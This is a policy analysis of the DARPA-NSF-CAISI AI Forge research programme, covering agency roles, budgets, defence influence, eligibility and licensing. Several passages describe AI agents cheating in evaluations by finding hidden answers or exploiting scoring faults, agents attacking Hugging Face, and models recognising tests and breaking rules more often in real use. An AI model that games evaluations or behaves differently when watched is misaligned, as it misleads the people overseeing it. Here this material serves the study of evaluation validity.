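CAISI's role in AI Forge is small and loosely defined. The launch letter on LessWrong, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, called the programme the "DARPA-NSF-CAISI AI Forge Program", and DARPA's guide described it as a joint effort of all three agencies. On the programme page, however, DARPA says it and NSF developed the programme "in close collaboration" with CAISI. Marge's slide on programme management lists DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead, and omits CAISI.

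CAISI gave guidance on the research challenges and is one of the thirteen government sponsors. According to GovSignals, only US universities and military academies may apply, and other federal agencies may not take part as subcontractors, so CAISI's scientists cannot join a project. These rules prevent government laboratories from competing with universities for funding, but they also exclude the government staff who have tested the most frontier models.

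AI Forge teams will not get access to models through CAISI's agreements. Marge's slides show the companies supplying model credits directly. NIST says evaluators "from across government" work under the agreements, so a university team would probably need separate consent from each developer.

CAISI could be most useful by testing what the teams produce. Marge lists "Scalable T&E infrastructure" (shared facilities for test and evaluation) but does not name an operator. Another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, is starting a programme to offer researchers a sequestered testbed, where the test material normally stays hidden from the people whose systems are being tested. Such a testbed would suit AI Forge, which still has no common test.

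### CAISI's own research

Much of CAISI's research concerns whether tests measure what they appear to measure. One post on NIST's page for the centre discusses AI agents that cheat in evaluations. An agent can cheat by finding the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look, or by exploiting a fault in the scoring software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried both. A tester who looks only at the scores will overestimate a cheating agent's skill.

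In autumn 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in a test that OpenAI had let continue after an alarm.

The centre has also drafted practices for making the results of automated language model benchmarks valid and reproducible. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments by 31 March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

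A related NIST publication, which ExecutiveGov summarised, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. Suppose a tester asks a model 50 questions 20 times each, and it gets 80% of the 1,000 answers right. If every answer were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. But if the model always gets the same 40 questions right and the same 10 wrong, repeating them adds no information, and the margin for the wider range of questions is about 11 points. The publication recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question.

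On 24 November NIST published a CAISI draft on measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. Uplift matters most for dangerous tasks, because a model that can answer difficult biology questions may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

Measuring uplift costs more than running a benchmark because it requires human participants. If 20% of novices can complete a task without AI and 30% can with it, a study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $2,000 a person for pay, supervision and laboratory time, the study would cost nearly $1.2 million.

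### Staff, money and leadership

That one study would take about 12% of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. CAISI's British counterpart gets about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If CAISI spent its whole budget on university research, it could pay for six AI Forge projects at the first cycle's maximum price and would have nothing left for testing models.

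CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and still had no permanent successor in early November. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in about April, according to the report that CNA relayed. A DARPA programme manager who wanted CAISI to commit staff to a three-year testing plan would have had trouble finding someone with the authority to agree.

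In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It still publishes guidance, such as its November draft. Two assessments it published in 2026 covered Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If only the government and the developer see the results for American models, university teams will not learn which of their methods would have caught a problem.

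### Three ways to split the work

Three problems in AI Forge's June 2026 list overlap with CAISI's remit: predictive evaluation, robustness benchmarks and test recognition, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. DARPA put test recognition under predictive evaluation, but it needs separate work.

If an agent can recognise tests, their results can be badly distorted. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and 10% of the runs it classifies as real. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will record a rate of 2.8%, but the rate in real use will be 10% if it never mistakes real use for a test.

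DARPA, NSF and CAISI could divide the work by the product each wants, by how mature the research is, or by how much of it must stay secret.

| Problem | By product | By maturity | By secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive evaluation | CAISI, because the product is a measurement | NSF for theory, DARPA for trial versions, CAISI for routine use | Universities for methods, defence agencies for tests on mission data |
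| Robustness benchmarks | CAISI for the benchmark, DARPA for new attacks and defences | DARPA to build them, CAISI to maintain them | Universities for published measures, CAISI for hidden tests |
| Test recognition | CAISI to measure it, DARPA to find ways of preventing it | NSF, because the research is at an early stage | CAISI, because published tests lose their value |

Dividing the work by product, with measurements going to CAISI and new methods to DARPA, works best for robustness benchmarks. A team that builds a defence would send it to CAISI, which would attack it and publish the score. NIST did much the same job for IARPA in TrojAI. However, the benchmark would only be as good as its attacks, and the best new attacks would come from DARPA's teams. Those teams would therefore have to keep supplying CAISI with attacks after their own projects ended, and would need funding to do so.

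Dividing the work by product suits predictive evaluation poorly. The missing method is a measurement, so CAISI would get the whole problem, and it lacks the money to solve it. Checking predictions also requires records of how agents performed in use, most of which belong to companies and the agencies that bought the systems. Agencies will mostly buy agents that did well in the test, so few records will exist for those that did badly. Someone would have to try a few low-scoring agents on harmless tasks to check whether the test ranked them correctly. DARPA could arrange this trial with a military partner more easily than CAISI could.

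For test recognition, the same people probably need to do both jobs. A team that changes a model's internal activations to stop it suspecting a test has to measure whether the change worked. If it did, the test results will look worse. In the example above, cutting recognition from 80% to 40% would raise the recorded rate of rule-breaking from 2.8% to 6.4%, although the agent had not changed, so a developer could easily conclude that the model had got worse when only the test had improved.

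The agencies could divide the work by maturity, with NSF funding early ideas, DARPA turning the promising ones into working tools, and CAISI writing them into guidance. Kraprayoon's memo divides funding in a similar way. Each agency would do what it does best, but the sequence is slow. A three-year NSF grant, a one-year AI Forge project and a year of drafting and public comment would take five years, and the models that prompted the research would be obsolete by then. CAISI has not waited for this sequence and is already writing benchmark practices for a field it considers immature.

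Robustness benchmarks never become mature in the sense this split requires, because attackers keep inventing new methods and whoever maintains a benchmark has to keep doing research. If DARPA hands a benchmark to CAISI and closes the programme, the scores will gradually stop reflecting how robust systems are to current attacks.

Test recognition reverses the order, because the earliest research needs the most advanced models. NSF would fund this problem first, as it is the least mature of the three, but small open models may not recognise tests at all. University grants rarely provide access to more advanced models, so CAISI would have to help from the start.

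The work could be divided by secrecy, with universities doing the open research, CAISI handling company secrets, and defence agencies doing the classified work. The boundary between CAISI and the defence agencies is already unclear. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments.

This split suits predictive evaluation fairly well, because a university can develop a method on invented scenarios and a cleared team can then try it on real ones. If the method fails on the real scenarios, the university may never find out why, so DARPA would need to arrange for cleared staff to write an unclassified account of each failure.

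Some tests need to stay secret even if they contain no military or company information, because developers can train on a published test, deliberately or because its text ends up in data from the web. AI Forge expects teams to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so it is a bad place to build tests that models should not recognise. Universities could publish ways of measuring whether models recognise a test, and CAISI could use them to write hidden tests.

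Outsiders can't check hidden tests, but CAISI could publish each test when it retires it, perhaps after a year. Critics would then see any mistakes, though too late to correct decisions that relied on the scores.

The product split is the best starting point because it gives each agency work it already does and keeps the people who invent a method from grading it. But DARPA should fund new kinds of measurement as well as new defences, and it should pay for CAISI's testing, which CAISI cannot afford. Testing budgeted at a tenth of AI Forge's $40 million would cost $4 million, or 40% of CAISI's annual funding. Test recognition should be a joint project, with CAISI giving researchers supervised access to models wherever developers agree.

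### Whether CAISI should fund or lead research

Some think tanks want CAISI to do much more than testing. The Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ proposal would give it a research directorate, and Fist and colleagues want it to sign contracts that subsidise companies' alignment work. CAISI sees new models early, so it could fund work on faults that have just appeared, while a DARPA manager would have to wait for someone to publish them. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News, though OpenAI has an interest in who tests its models. A stronger CAISI would not necessarily fund outside research.

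Few people appear to have argued publicly that CAISI should stay out of research funding, but the six duties officials have assigned to it do not include making grants. Its May agreements provide only for "targeted research" with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* would place even some of the measurement work outside CAISI, in a benchmarking hub led by the Pentagon's AI office and innovation unit. The federation also published the CAISI+ proposal, but its memos are by different people and don't represent a single position.

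There are good reasons to keep CAISI mainly to testing and standards. Developers share unreleased models with it partly because it does not compete with them or pay their rivals. If it funded research, it would also have to judge methods it had paid for, a conflict that TrojAI avoided. A milder version of this conflict could arise in AI Forge, where the Governing Council selects the projects but CAISI, as a sponsor and adviser, might influence its choices. Either CAISI's staff should have no say in choosing the projects, or another part of NIST should test them.

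The centre's independence also matters. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. For a research programme, the risk is that performers and companies stop trusting the scores. A university team whose method fails on an American model needs to know that nobody changed the result to protect or embarrass the company.

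CAISI's testing work may soon grow anyway. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the group was considering how government could verify companies' safety claims itself (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He also suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards. If CAISI has to check the claims, it will have even less time for research. Private auditors would need methods too if they did the checking, so AI Forge should invite them to its demonstrations.

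On balance, CAISI should do its own research on measurement, advise on the programme's research questions and test the results, while DARPA and NSF hold most of the funding. CAISI would still benefit from its own small fund for urgent questions. After an incident like the Hugging Face one, for example, it could pay a university to recreate the conditions within weeks, without waiting for the next AI Forge call.

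### Signs of a bad division

Duplicate benchmarks are the easiest sign of overlap to spot. CAISI is writing practices for benchmark tests, and AI Forge's first list asked universities for credible benchmarks of robustness. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, sets out a separate way to judge AI systems. Some duplication is useful, because one test can expose a fault in another. But when two tests of the same ability rank the same models differently and nobody is responsible for finding out why, the duplication is wasteful and companies will quote whichever result is more flattering.

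A division can also fail because testers don't adopt the results. A good method may work only when the team that developed it runs it, or may give a score no official knows how to use. NIST has published a report that sketches a way of judging whether an AI standard meets its goals, such as reducing harm and encouraging innovation. For a new method, a programme manager can use a simpler check: whether any evaluator outside the team has run it on a model the team did not choose. If nobody has done so a year after the demonstration, CAISI probably got involved too late. Its evaluators should help write the milestones, so that teams know from the start what a tester needs.

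The most serious warning sign would be that nobody tries the methods on a frontier model. TrojAI stopped at models of about seven billion parameters, and DARPA chose small open models for AI Quantified. AI Forge could repeat this if its teams use only models they can download, so each final report should list the models tested and their release dates. At the first cycle's maximum price per project, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects. CAISI could try the five most promising methods on current models with two people working for two months on each, a total of 20 person-months.

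## What defence priorities do to the research

Eleven of AI Forge's thirteen government sponsors are defence or intelligence bodies, and their needs shape the research questions. The sponsors on GovSignals' list fall into four groups:

- the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, US Cyber Command and US Special Operations Command, which would use the systems;
- four Defense Department bodies that develop or buy technology, namely DARPA, the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Innovation Unit, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction;
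- IARPA and "IC", the intelligence agencies as a group;
- NSF and CAISI, the only civilian members.

No department responsible for health, transport or education belongs to the forum. Marge's slides show two advisory boards for it, one for the frontier AI companies and one for national security, but none for civilian users. NSF could represent those users as co-lead, but its launch announcement describes the programme in the same national security terms as DARPA's.

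### How the mission changes the questions

In its guide, DARPA starts with systems whose decisions have life-or-death consequences. A shop can tolerate a wrong refund, so 3,000 error-free tests were enough for the refund assistant. If a commander will accept only one fatal mistake in a million decisions, testers need about 3 million error-free tests to be 95% confident that a system meets that standard, and the tests would have to resemble real combat. DARPA therefore asks for other evidence, including causal explanations of a model's behaviour. Hospitals could use the same methods.

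DARPA also expects systems to act too fast for traditional human supervision. If an agent takes ten actions a second and a person needs five seconds to check each one, checking everything would take 50 people. DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the rest afterwards. If 1% of actions are high-stakes, one person can check them all. But if the sorting software misclassifies 2% of those as routine, about seven an hour will go ahead without approval. DARPA wants models to stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, but none of its challenges addresses which decisions an agent should never make at that speed.

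An AI agent that works at several classification levels may read a secret document and then draft an unclassified email. Older military computer systems label everything a program writes as secret once it has read something secret. With an AI agent, this rule prevents leaks but soon makes all the agent's work secret, including the email. Researchers have to find out what the agent can safely release.

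DARPA states that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, which takes a side on a disputed question before the research begins. It accepts that engineers could retrain a model periodically instead, but considers this too slow for many conflicts. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, is more cautious and lets manufacturers make significant changes to an AI device without fresh approval only within limits it authorised beforehand. Both agencies may be right for their own users, since an outdated model can lead to deaths in a war, while a hospital can usually wait for a checked update. But a team funded under this challenge has little reason to report that continual learning is not worth the risk.

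### Sorting the fifteen challenges

One way to measure the military influence is to remove the military wording from each challenge in the June 2026 list. If a bank, hospital or online shop would still have the problem, and the same solution would suit it, solving the challenge would help any deployer.

| Who benefits | Challenges | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any deployer (11) | All five on interpretability; steerability, provenance and predictive evaluation; poisoned data, adaptive attackers and robustness benchmarks | Civil users have the same problem and could use the same solution |
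| Any deployer, but with stricter military requirements (2) | Sandboxing; groups of agents under attack | Companies need both, but few handle classified data or must carry on after an enemy captures some of their agents |
| Mainly military users (2) | Intervention during use; continual learning | Both assume that stopping or waiting costs too much |

The last row is the most debatable. A bank can freeze a misbehaving agent and apologise to its customers, but freezing an agent during an air defence operation could be as dangerous as letting it continue. Self-driving cars and power grids are civil exceptions, because stopping them suddenly can also do harm. Fraudsters change tactics quickly, but a bank can usually retrain its model overnight.

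On this count, the military sponsors have influenced the choice of subjects less than DARPA's language suggests. They may have influenced the tests more, because DARPA wants benchmarks relevant to its missions. A general method for explaining agents could work well for intelligence analysts and poorly for nurses, and this has probably happened if every demonstration uses a defence scenario.

The second list is similar. Three of its four main questions, as GovSignals reports them, mention a mission, but neither of the two mainly military challenges still has its own heading.

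Several things civil users need are missing or thin:

- **Discrimination.** No challenge covers systems that treat groups of people unfairly.
- **Explanations for the people affected.** DARPA wants explanations for operators and officials. A person refused a loan needs one that helps her to appeal.
- **Personal privacy.** DARPA names it among the demands of national security work, but only the sandboxing challenge comes close to it.
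- **Harm from systems that work as designed.** A companion chatbot could make lonely users dependent on it without any failure, attack or loss of control.

These needs mostly concern customers and citizens, who have no sponsor in the forum. AI Forge does not have to cover everything. NSF can fund these subjects through ordinary grants, but researchers cannot count on that, because the grants it cancelled in 2025 included many on diversity and misinformation.

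### What a military sponsor offers

Defence agencies use AI where failures can kill people, so they have more reason than most customers to pay for evidence that it works. They also spend enough to attract AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). DARPA tells companies that joining AI Forge will increase their national security credibility and let them help shape the tools for verifying AI.

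However, the Defense Department has not waited for that evidence. By 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. DARPA published its first research questions a month later. Companies have less reason to produce evidence for a customer that buys without it. The argument would be stronger if a defence agency rejected a system, or limited its use, because of an AI Forge result.

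Defence money has been fairly steady. DARPA and IARPA have funded work on explanations, robustness and hidden triggers since 2017, under presidents of both parties. This steadiness helps the field more than any one team, since an AI Forge project ends after a year. Congress can also narrow what the military may fund, as it did in 1969, when the Mansfield Amendment barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct link to a military function.

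Political support may be the largest advantage. The administration that took "safety" out of CAISI's name also asked DARPA for work that many people would call safety research. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Nonnecke called the opacity of AI models "a serious national security risk" and saw a bipartisan consensus emerging on many of the plan's provisions. That support has hardly been tested by unwelcome results. A finding that a system the military already relies on is unsafe would test it, and if AI Forge publishes only successes, outsiders should be suspicious.

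### Dual use, refusal and secrecy

Research that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful in weapons and surveillance. DARPA is open about this, since AI Forge is meant to speed up the adoption of AI by federal agencies as well as industry. The usual justification is that the military will use AI anyway, so it should use AI that works. This is persuasive for systems already in service, but much weaker for uses that unreliability still prevents, because the research would remove that obstacle.

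Anthropic's objections to two military uses of its models show the difference. In early 2026 the company asked for its defence contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because it did not consider today's frontier models reliable enough for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it regarded this as a violation of their rights. Successful robustness research could answer the objection about weapons, but no technical result could answer the one about surveillance, and a more reliable model would make the surveillance more effective.

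Some researchers refuse military money on principle. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has done so for decades and relied on civilian funders such as NSF. Others may apply instead, but few academics specialise in interpretability, so even a few refusals could matter. AI Forge offers researchers who refuse no purely civilian route, even through NSF. The University of Michigan has joined the forum, but membership is an administrative decision and shows little about what its researchers will accept. Programme managers can check for this problem by comparing the applicants with the academics who publish most in the field.

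Secrecy could limit who learns from the work. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Secrecy can be justified when publishing would give attackers instructions, but it also keeps hospitals and banks from learning about faults in models they also use, and independent researchers from finding mistakes in the remedy. DARPA's answer for AI Forge is to fund only work that universities can publish.

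### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's two exceptions led to the most serious dispute so far between the department and an AI developer. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March the defence secretary barred its products from the department's supply chain under two laws.

In August a federal judge in California found the action under one law unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the action under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that this law does not require a hostile motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but considered only what the company does.

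Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank sided with the department. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that he thought a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

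It is not publicly known whether the dispute has changed any company's part in AI Forge. DARPA held its workshop with the eight unnamed companies a month before the break. The ban could still affect the research. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the 2018 law lets agencies exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as main contracts. If the ban covers Riverside Research's subcontracts with universities, the university teams could not use Anthropic's Claude models in their projects, although the company's researchers have produced some of the best-known interpretability methods. Whether it covers them probably depends on the form of DARPA's agreement with Riverside and the wording of the ban.

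Harris and Cho report that the dispute has made contractors cautious, so university lawyers may tell teams to avoid Claude even if the ban does not apply. DARPA could prevent this by stating in each call which models teams may use. Civilian agencies do not have this problem. BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic agreed a government-wide discount with the General Services Administration in October. NSF could therefore pay for tests on Claude separately.

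Other developers that have seen a rival lose defence work over the conditions it set may also hesitate to show government researchers their models' refusals or weaknesses. But the department needs tools that work on more than one company's model. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a fast-tracked migration to other suppliers. An interpretability tool that works only on the old model would have been useless within months.

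The case also shows a gap in AI Forge's definition of control. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. That refusal was a failure if control means carrying out the operator's intent, but the developer may have seen it as a safeguard that worked. A method that makes models follow operators more faithfully could also remove restrictions that the developer or the law imposed for good reason. Teams working on steerability should therefore report which refusals they counted as errors and who decided. No challenge covers how a system should respond to an unlawful order.

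### How the fundamental-research rule works

Researchers can publish AI Forge's results because DARPA (2026) classes the work as fundamental research. The category comes from a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, and includes both basic and applied research. Under the directive, the government should restrict such results only by classifying them, unless a statute requires otherwise.

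A standard clause in defence contracts forbids the contractor to release information about the work without approval. The clause exempts projects that involve no controlled defence information and that a contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. Export law has a similar exception for technology that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. AI Forge's open-source licensing, preferably under Apache 2.0, goes further than either exception.

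However, the rule protects the results of research, not everything that goes into it. A team that depends on the operational data AI Forge promises, or on a company's confidential details of its model, may be unable to publish enough for others to repeat its work. Universities must also apply basic security measures to non-public contract information. Private data on human subjects is a common worry, but GovSignals says it does not count as controlled government information merely because a data-use agreement covers it.

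Companies can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. The exception for publishable results might not have helped a team whose experiments relied on either model.

The protection also ends when the military starts to adapt the result. If a university publishes a way to detect a failing agent and a defence agency then tunes it for a weapon, the agency can classify the tuned version and any weaknesses it finds. DARPA asked about classified work in its request for information, which suggests that it expects some follow-on projects of this kind. The government may also classify fundamental research while it is under way, and a president could replace the directive, since it is not a statute.

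An unclassified account of the general weakness would limit the damage, as with tests on classified scenarios. Otherwise civil users may keep relying on a method that the military knows is broken. A likely sign of this problem would be that a method disappears from the open literature soon after a defence agency adopts it.

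## Choosing who does the research

An ARPA-style programme depends heavily on the organisations it hires. Five kinds could do research on AI interpretability, control and robustness: universities, frontier AI companies, nonprofit safety laboratories, defence contractors and national laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists argues that much of the expertise is now in universities, start-ups and leading AI companies, and no longer in traditional government laboratories. Expertise is only one consideration. The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody appears to have compared all five on the same task.

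| Performer | Skill | Access to frontier models | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Strong on new methods, short of engineers | Poor without a company's help | High | Slow to hire and sign contracts | Low |
| Frontier AI companies | Strongest on current models | Full, but only to their own | Low when judging their own products | Fast | Very high |
| Nonprofit safety laboratories | Strong on evaluation and control, but small | By invitation | High, though they need the invitations | Fast | Medium |
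| Defence contractors | Strong on testing and secure systems | What they can buy | Fair, since they want the next contract | Fast once under contract | Medium to high |
| National laboratories | Strong on computing and measurement | Limited | High towards companies, low towards government | Slow to start, able to continue for decades | Medium |

University research is cheap largely because doctoral students do much of the work. Universities also train the people whom other organisations want to hire. But few university groups employ engineers who can turn a prototype into a tool that others rely on. The programme gets little beyond a paper if nobody maintains a project's software after its main author graduates.

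Only a frontier AI company can examine its newest models without restriction. A senior researcher there might plausibly cost $1 million a year in pay and overheads, though this is a guess. At that rate, the $1.5 million that AI Forge allowed each project in its first cycle would pay for one person for 18 months. The company might also have done the work without government money. A manager should worry if a funded company reports results only on its own models and gives outsiders no way to reproduce them.

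Nonprofit laboratories such as METR and Redwood Research can hire full-time engineers and move quickly. METR, for example, published its report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the attack ended. These organisations are small, so a large programme could easily need more staff than they have. A sign of this would be the same few people appearing in several proposals.

Defence contractors already have cleared staff and know how military approval works. Kitware, for example, leads the testing in AI Quantified and builds physical attacks for SABER. But contractors may keep their software to themselves, and a tool that only the contractor's staff can run will be expensive to keep using.

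National laboratories can offer more computing power than any university. In a four-year, $10 million project on new materials, Berkeley Lab is working with two other national laboratories, as well as MIT and Ohio State University, and using the Energy Department's supercomputers to test hundreds of hypotheses at once. The laboratories could similarly help interpretability researchers study openly released models, but the research might drift towards whatever suits a laboratory's existing machines and projects.

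A good team would combine several kinds of organisation. University researchers could develop a method, a company engineer could run it on a current model, and a nonprofit laboratory could try to show that it doesn't work. AI Forge allows part of this arrangement.

### Who may take part in AI Forge

Only US universities and military academies may lead an AI Forge project. They may bring in consultants, companies and other universities with Riverside Research's approval. A nonprofit laboratory could probably join this way too, but GovSignals does not specifically mention such laboratories.

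National laboratories may not take part, even as subcontractors. The same applies to federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government, and to university-affiliated research centres, which do long-term work for the Defense Department. Procurement rules already limit how far federally funded centres may compete for government work, and excluding them leaves more money for teaching and training students. But the exclusion also keeps out some of the most experienced people at participating universities. MIT can apply only without its Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon has to leave out its Software Engineering Institute.

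In June, DARPA asked universities to list their agreements with affiliated centres that could supply engineers for research needing a lot of computing. Two months later, these centres could not take part. DARPA does not appear to have explained the change. A university that had planned to use its centre's engineers would have had to find others.

Limiting each university to one abstract per cycle gives small universities as many chances as large ones, and disadvantages universities with several strong groups. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining any number of other universities' abstracts as co-leads, which does not use up their own university's place. But another university then has to lead the project, and the team needs an extra subcontract.

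Universities can also make the internal choice fairer. When NSF limited universities to two preliminary applications for its AI institutes, UC Santa Cruz's *Limited Submission* (2020) announced a campus competition, with an independent faculty committee to review the entries if there were too many. A similar committee would give junior researchers a better chance in AI Forge than a private decision by the research office. But it might favour safe proposals, because committees tend to prefer ideas that nobody dislikes.

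The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. This stops a well-known professor from lending their name to work that students do alone. The rule is hardest on professors with heavy teaching loads, although a project may pay the university to release them from a course. Co-leads have no minimum, so a famous co-lead could still contribute very little, although reviewers consider whether the stated commitments are enough.

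### Citizenship and vetting

The lead researcher and co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. DARPA probably wants people it can bring into later classified work, and it may also want to reduce the risk that a foreign government learns of results early. The rule excludes professors who have recently arrived from abroad from these roles, however good their work. A researcher on an H-1B work visa can direct the technical work but can't hold either title, so the formal leader may not be the person who understands the project best.

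Not every government AI programme restricts who can lead a project. For a 2023 call, the University of Southern California listed no limits on who could lead one of the US National Science Foundation's AI institutes. The awards were worth $16–20 million each, far more than an AI Forge project.

Every foreign participant in AI Forge needs approval, which requires a written justification, an online form and two identity documents. Permanent residents may lead a project but need the same approval. A team can name people in its abstract before they are approved, but they need approval before the pitch phase, so universities do the paperwork for teams that may never win an award.

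Getting approval for foreign team members is a substantial burden because more than half of new computer science doctorates in the United States go to students on temporary visas. A team with six students and four postdocs might easily need five or more approvals. If approvals are slow, professors will start choosing team members by nationality. One sign of this would be project teams with a much smaller share of foreign students than their departments.

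The Pentagon's wider vetting of academics gives reason to expect problems. Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* that the department's inspector general found two overseers were not enough to check 27,000 research awards for links to adversaries. The Pentagon now plans to have software do the screening. Its rules do not disqualify someone just for writing a paper with a scientist in China, so officials have to examine each academic's outside funding and positions. Software can find a co-author quickly but is worse at judging what the relationship involved. David Cattler, who led the agency that screens people for security clearances, told Sternstein that such tools should only support human analysts.

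### Licences for the results

AI Forge expects permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the results. GovSignals encourages the Apache 2.0 licence, while the MIT and BSD licences, also permissive, need government approval. DARPA had given the MIT licence as an example in June. One likely reason for the new preference is that Apache 2.0 explicitly licenses any patents the contributors hold on the work. The MIT and BSD licences do not, so someone using the software could later face a patent claim.

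These terms let hospitals, small companies and rival researchers use a method without negotiating for it. They discourage partners who need exclusive rights, such as a start-up whose main asset is its software. The list of existing inventions that teams attach to their abstracts must include ones they do not intend to share, because an open-source tool is of little use if it needs a private component to run. An outsider can check whether it does by installing the tool on a new computer and running it.

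A permissive licence also makes the results available to hostile governments. That is usually an acceptable risk for defences and tests, because independent researchers can find faults in them. Releasing software that automates attacks is harder to justify, so a team working on adaptive attackers might release the defence first and the attack later.

### What the computing credits can buy

In its guide, DARPA promises university researchers access to "frontier-scale compute and models". In the first cycle, this meant cloud services. Applicants estimated cloud and hardware costs separately and left them out of the main budget. GovSignals gave no limit per project and asked only for a realistic, justified estimate.

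Keeping these costs separate is a good idea, because otherwise a team would have to choose between hiring a student and running an experiment. Tracing 100 failures in long tasks, with 6,000 partial runs each at an assumed $1 a run, would use $600,000 of credits. But without a published limit, a team cannot know how ambitious its proposal can be, and the council may reject sound proposals because their estimates are too high.

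Model credits cover only sending questions to a model and getting answers back, so a team that needs to study a model's internals has to download one and use computing credits to run it on rented processors. Several of the strongest downloadable models come from Chinese companies, and a university may hesitate to base a Pentagon project on one.

The fifteen challenges in DARPA's June 2026 list differ in what they need:

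- **Model credits are enough for eight.** These are long-horizon failures, AI-made science, provenance, sandboxing, predictive evaluation, adaptive attackers, groups of agents under attack, and robustness benchmarks.
- **Model credits are enough for part of three.** A team can trace an agent's plans, write automated explanations or withdraw an agent's tools from outside. It needs the internals to check that an explanation is faithful to what the model did, or to correct an agent by changing its activations.
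- **The other four need weights or the ability to train a model.** These are causal interpretability, steerability, poisoned training data and continual learning.

Most items on the list therefore suit the available access, but causal interpretability is one of four that do not. Teams working on it can make progress on downloaded models but will not learn whether their methods work on the systems the military is buying.

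A company could solve this without releasing its weights. The researchers would send it their software, and company staff would run the experiment on the model and return the results. Marge's slides include "company liaisons" in the forum's design, who could arrange such experiments. The company would have to agree beforehand not to withhold unfavourable results, or the university would lose the independence that made it worth hiring.

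### What the companies have committed

No company appears to have announced what it will give AI Forge. Marge's slides suggest that, in return for credits and computing power, companies would get intellectual property, early software, potential recruits and help with clearances for secure facilities. He names no companies or amounts. It is unclear who paid for the first cycle's cloud credits.

The US defence department's agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, do not fill the gap for university researchers, because they cover use on the department's classified networks (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic*, 2026). These may not be the same eight companies that attended AI Forge's January workshop.

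The military has excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, but contractors don't have to remove the company's products unless a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A university that wants to study Claude should therefore ask Riverside Research whether its agreement with DARPA contains such a direction. The answer could change during the project.

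Managers can check whether companies have given the access they promised by asking each team, three months into its project, which models it has used and what it was able to do with them. If most teams are using models that anyone can download or buy, the companies have contributed little beyond advice.

### What $1.5 million buys

In June DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. GovSignals gives the first cycle's limit as $1.5 million. Teams could spend the money on professors' salaries and release from teaching, postdocs, students, travel, subcontractors and overhead.

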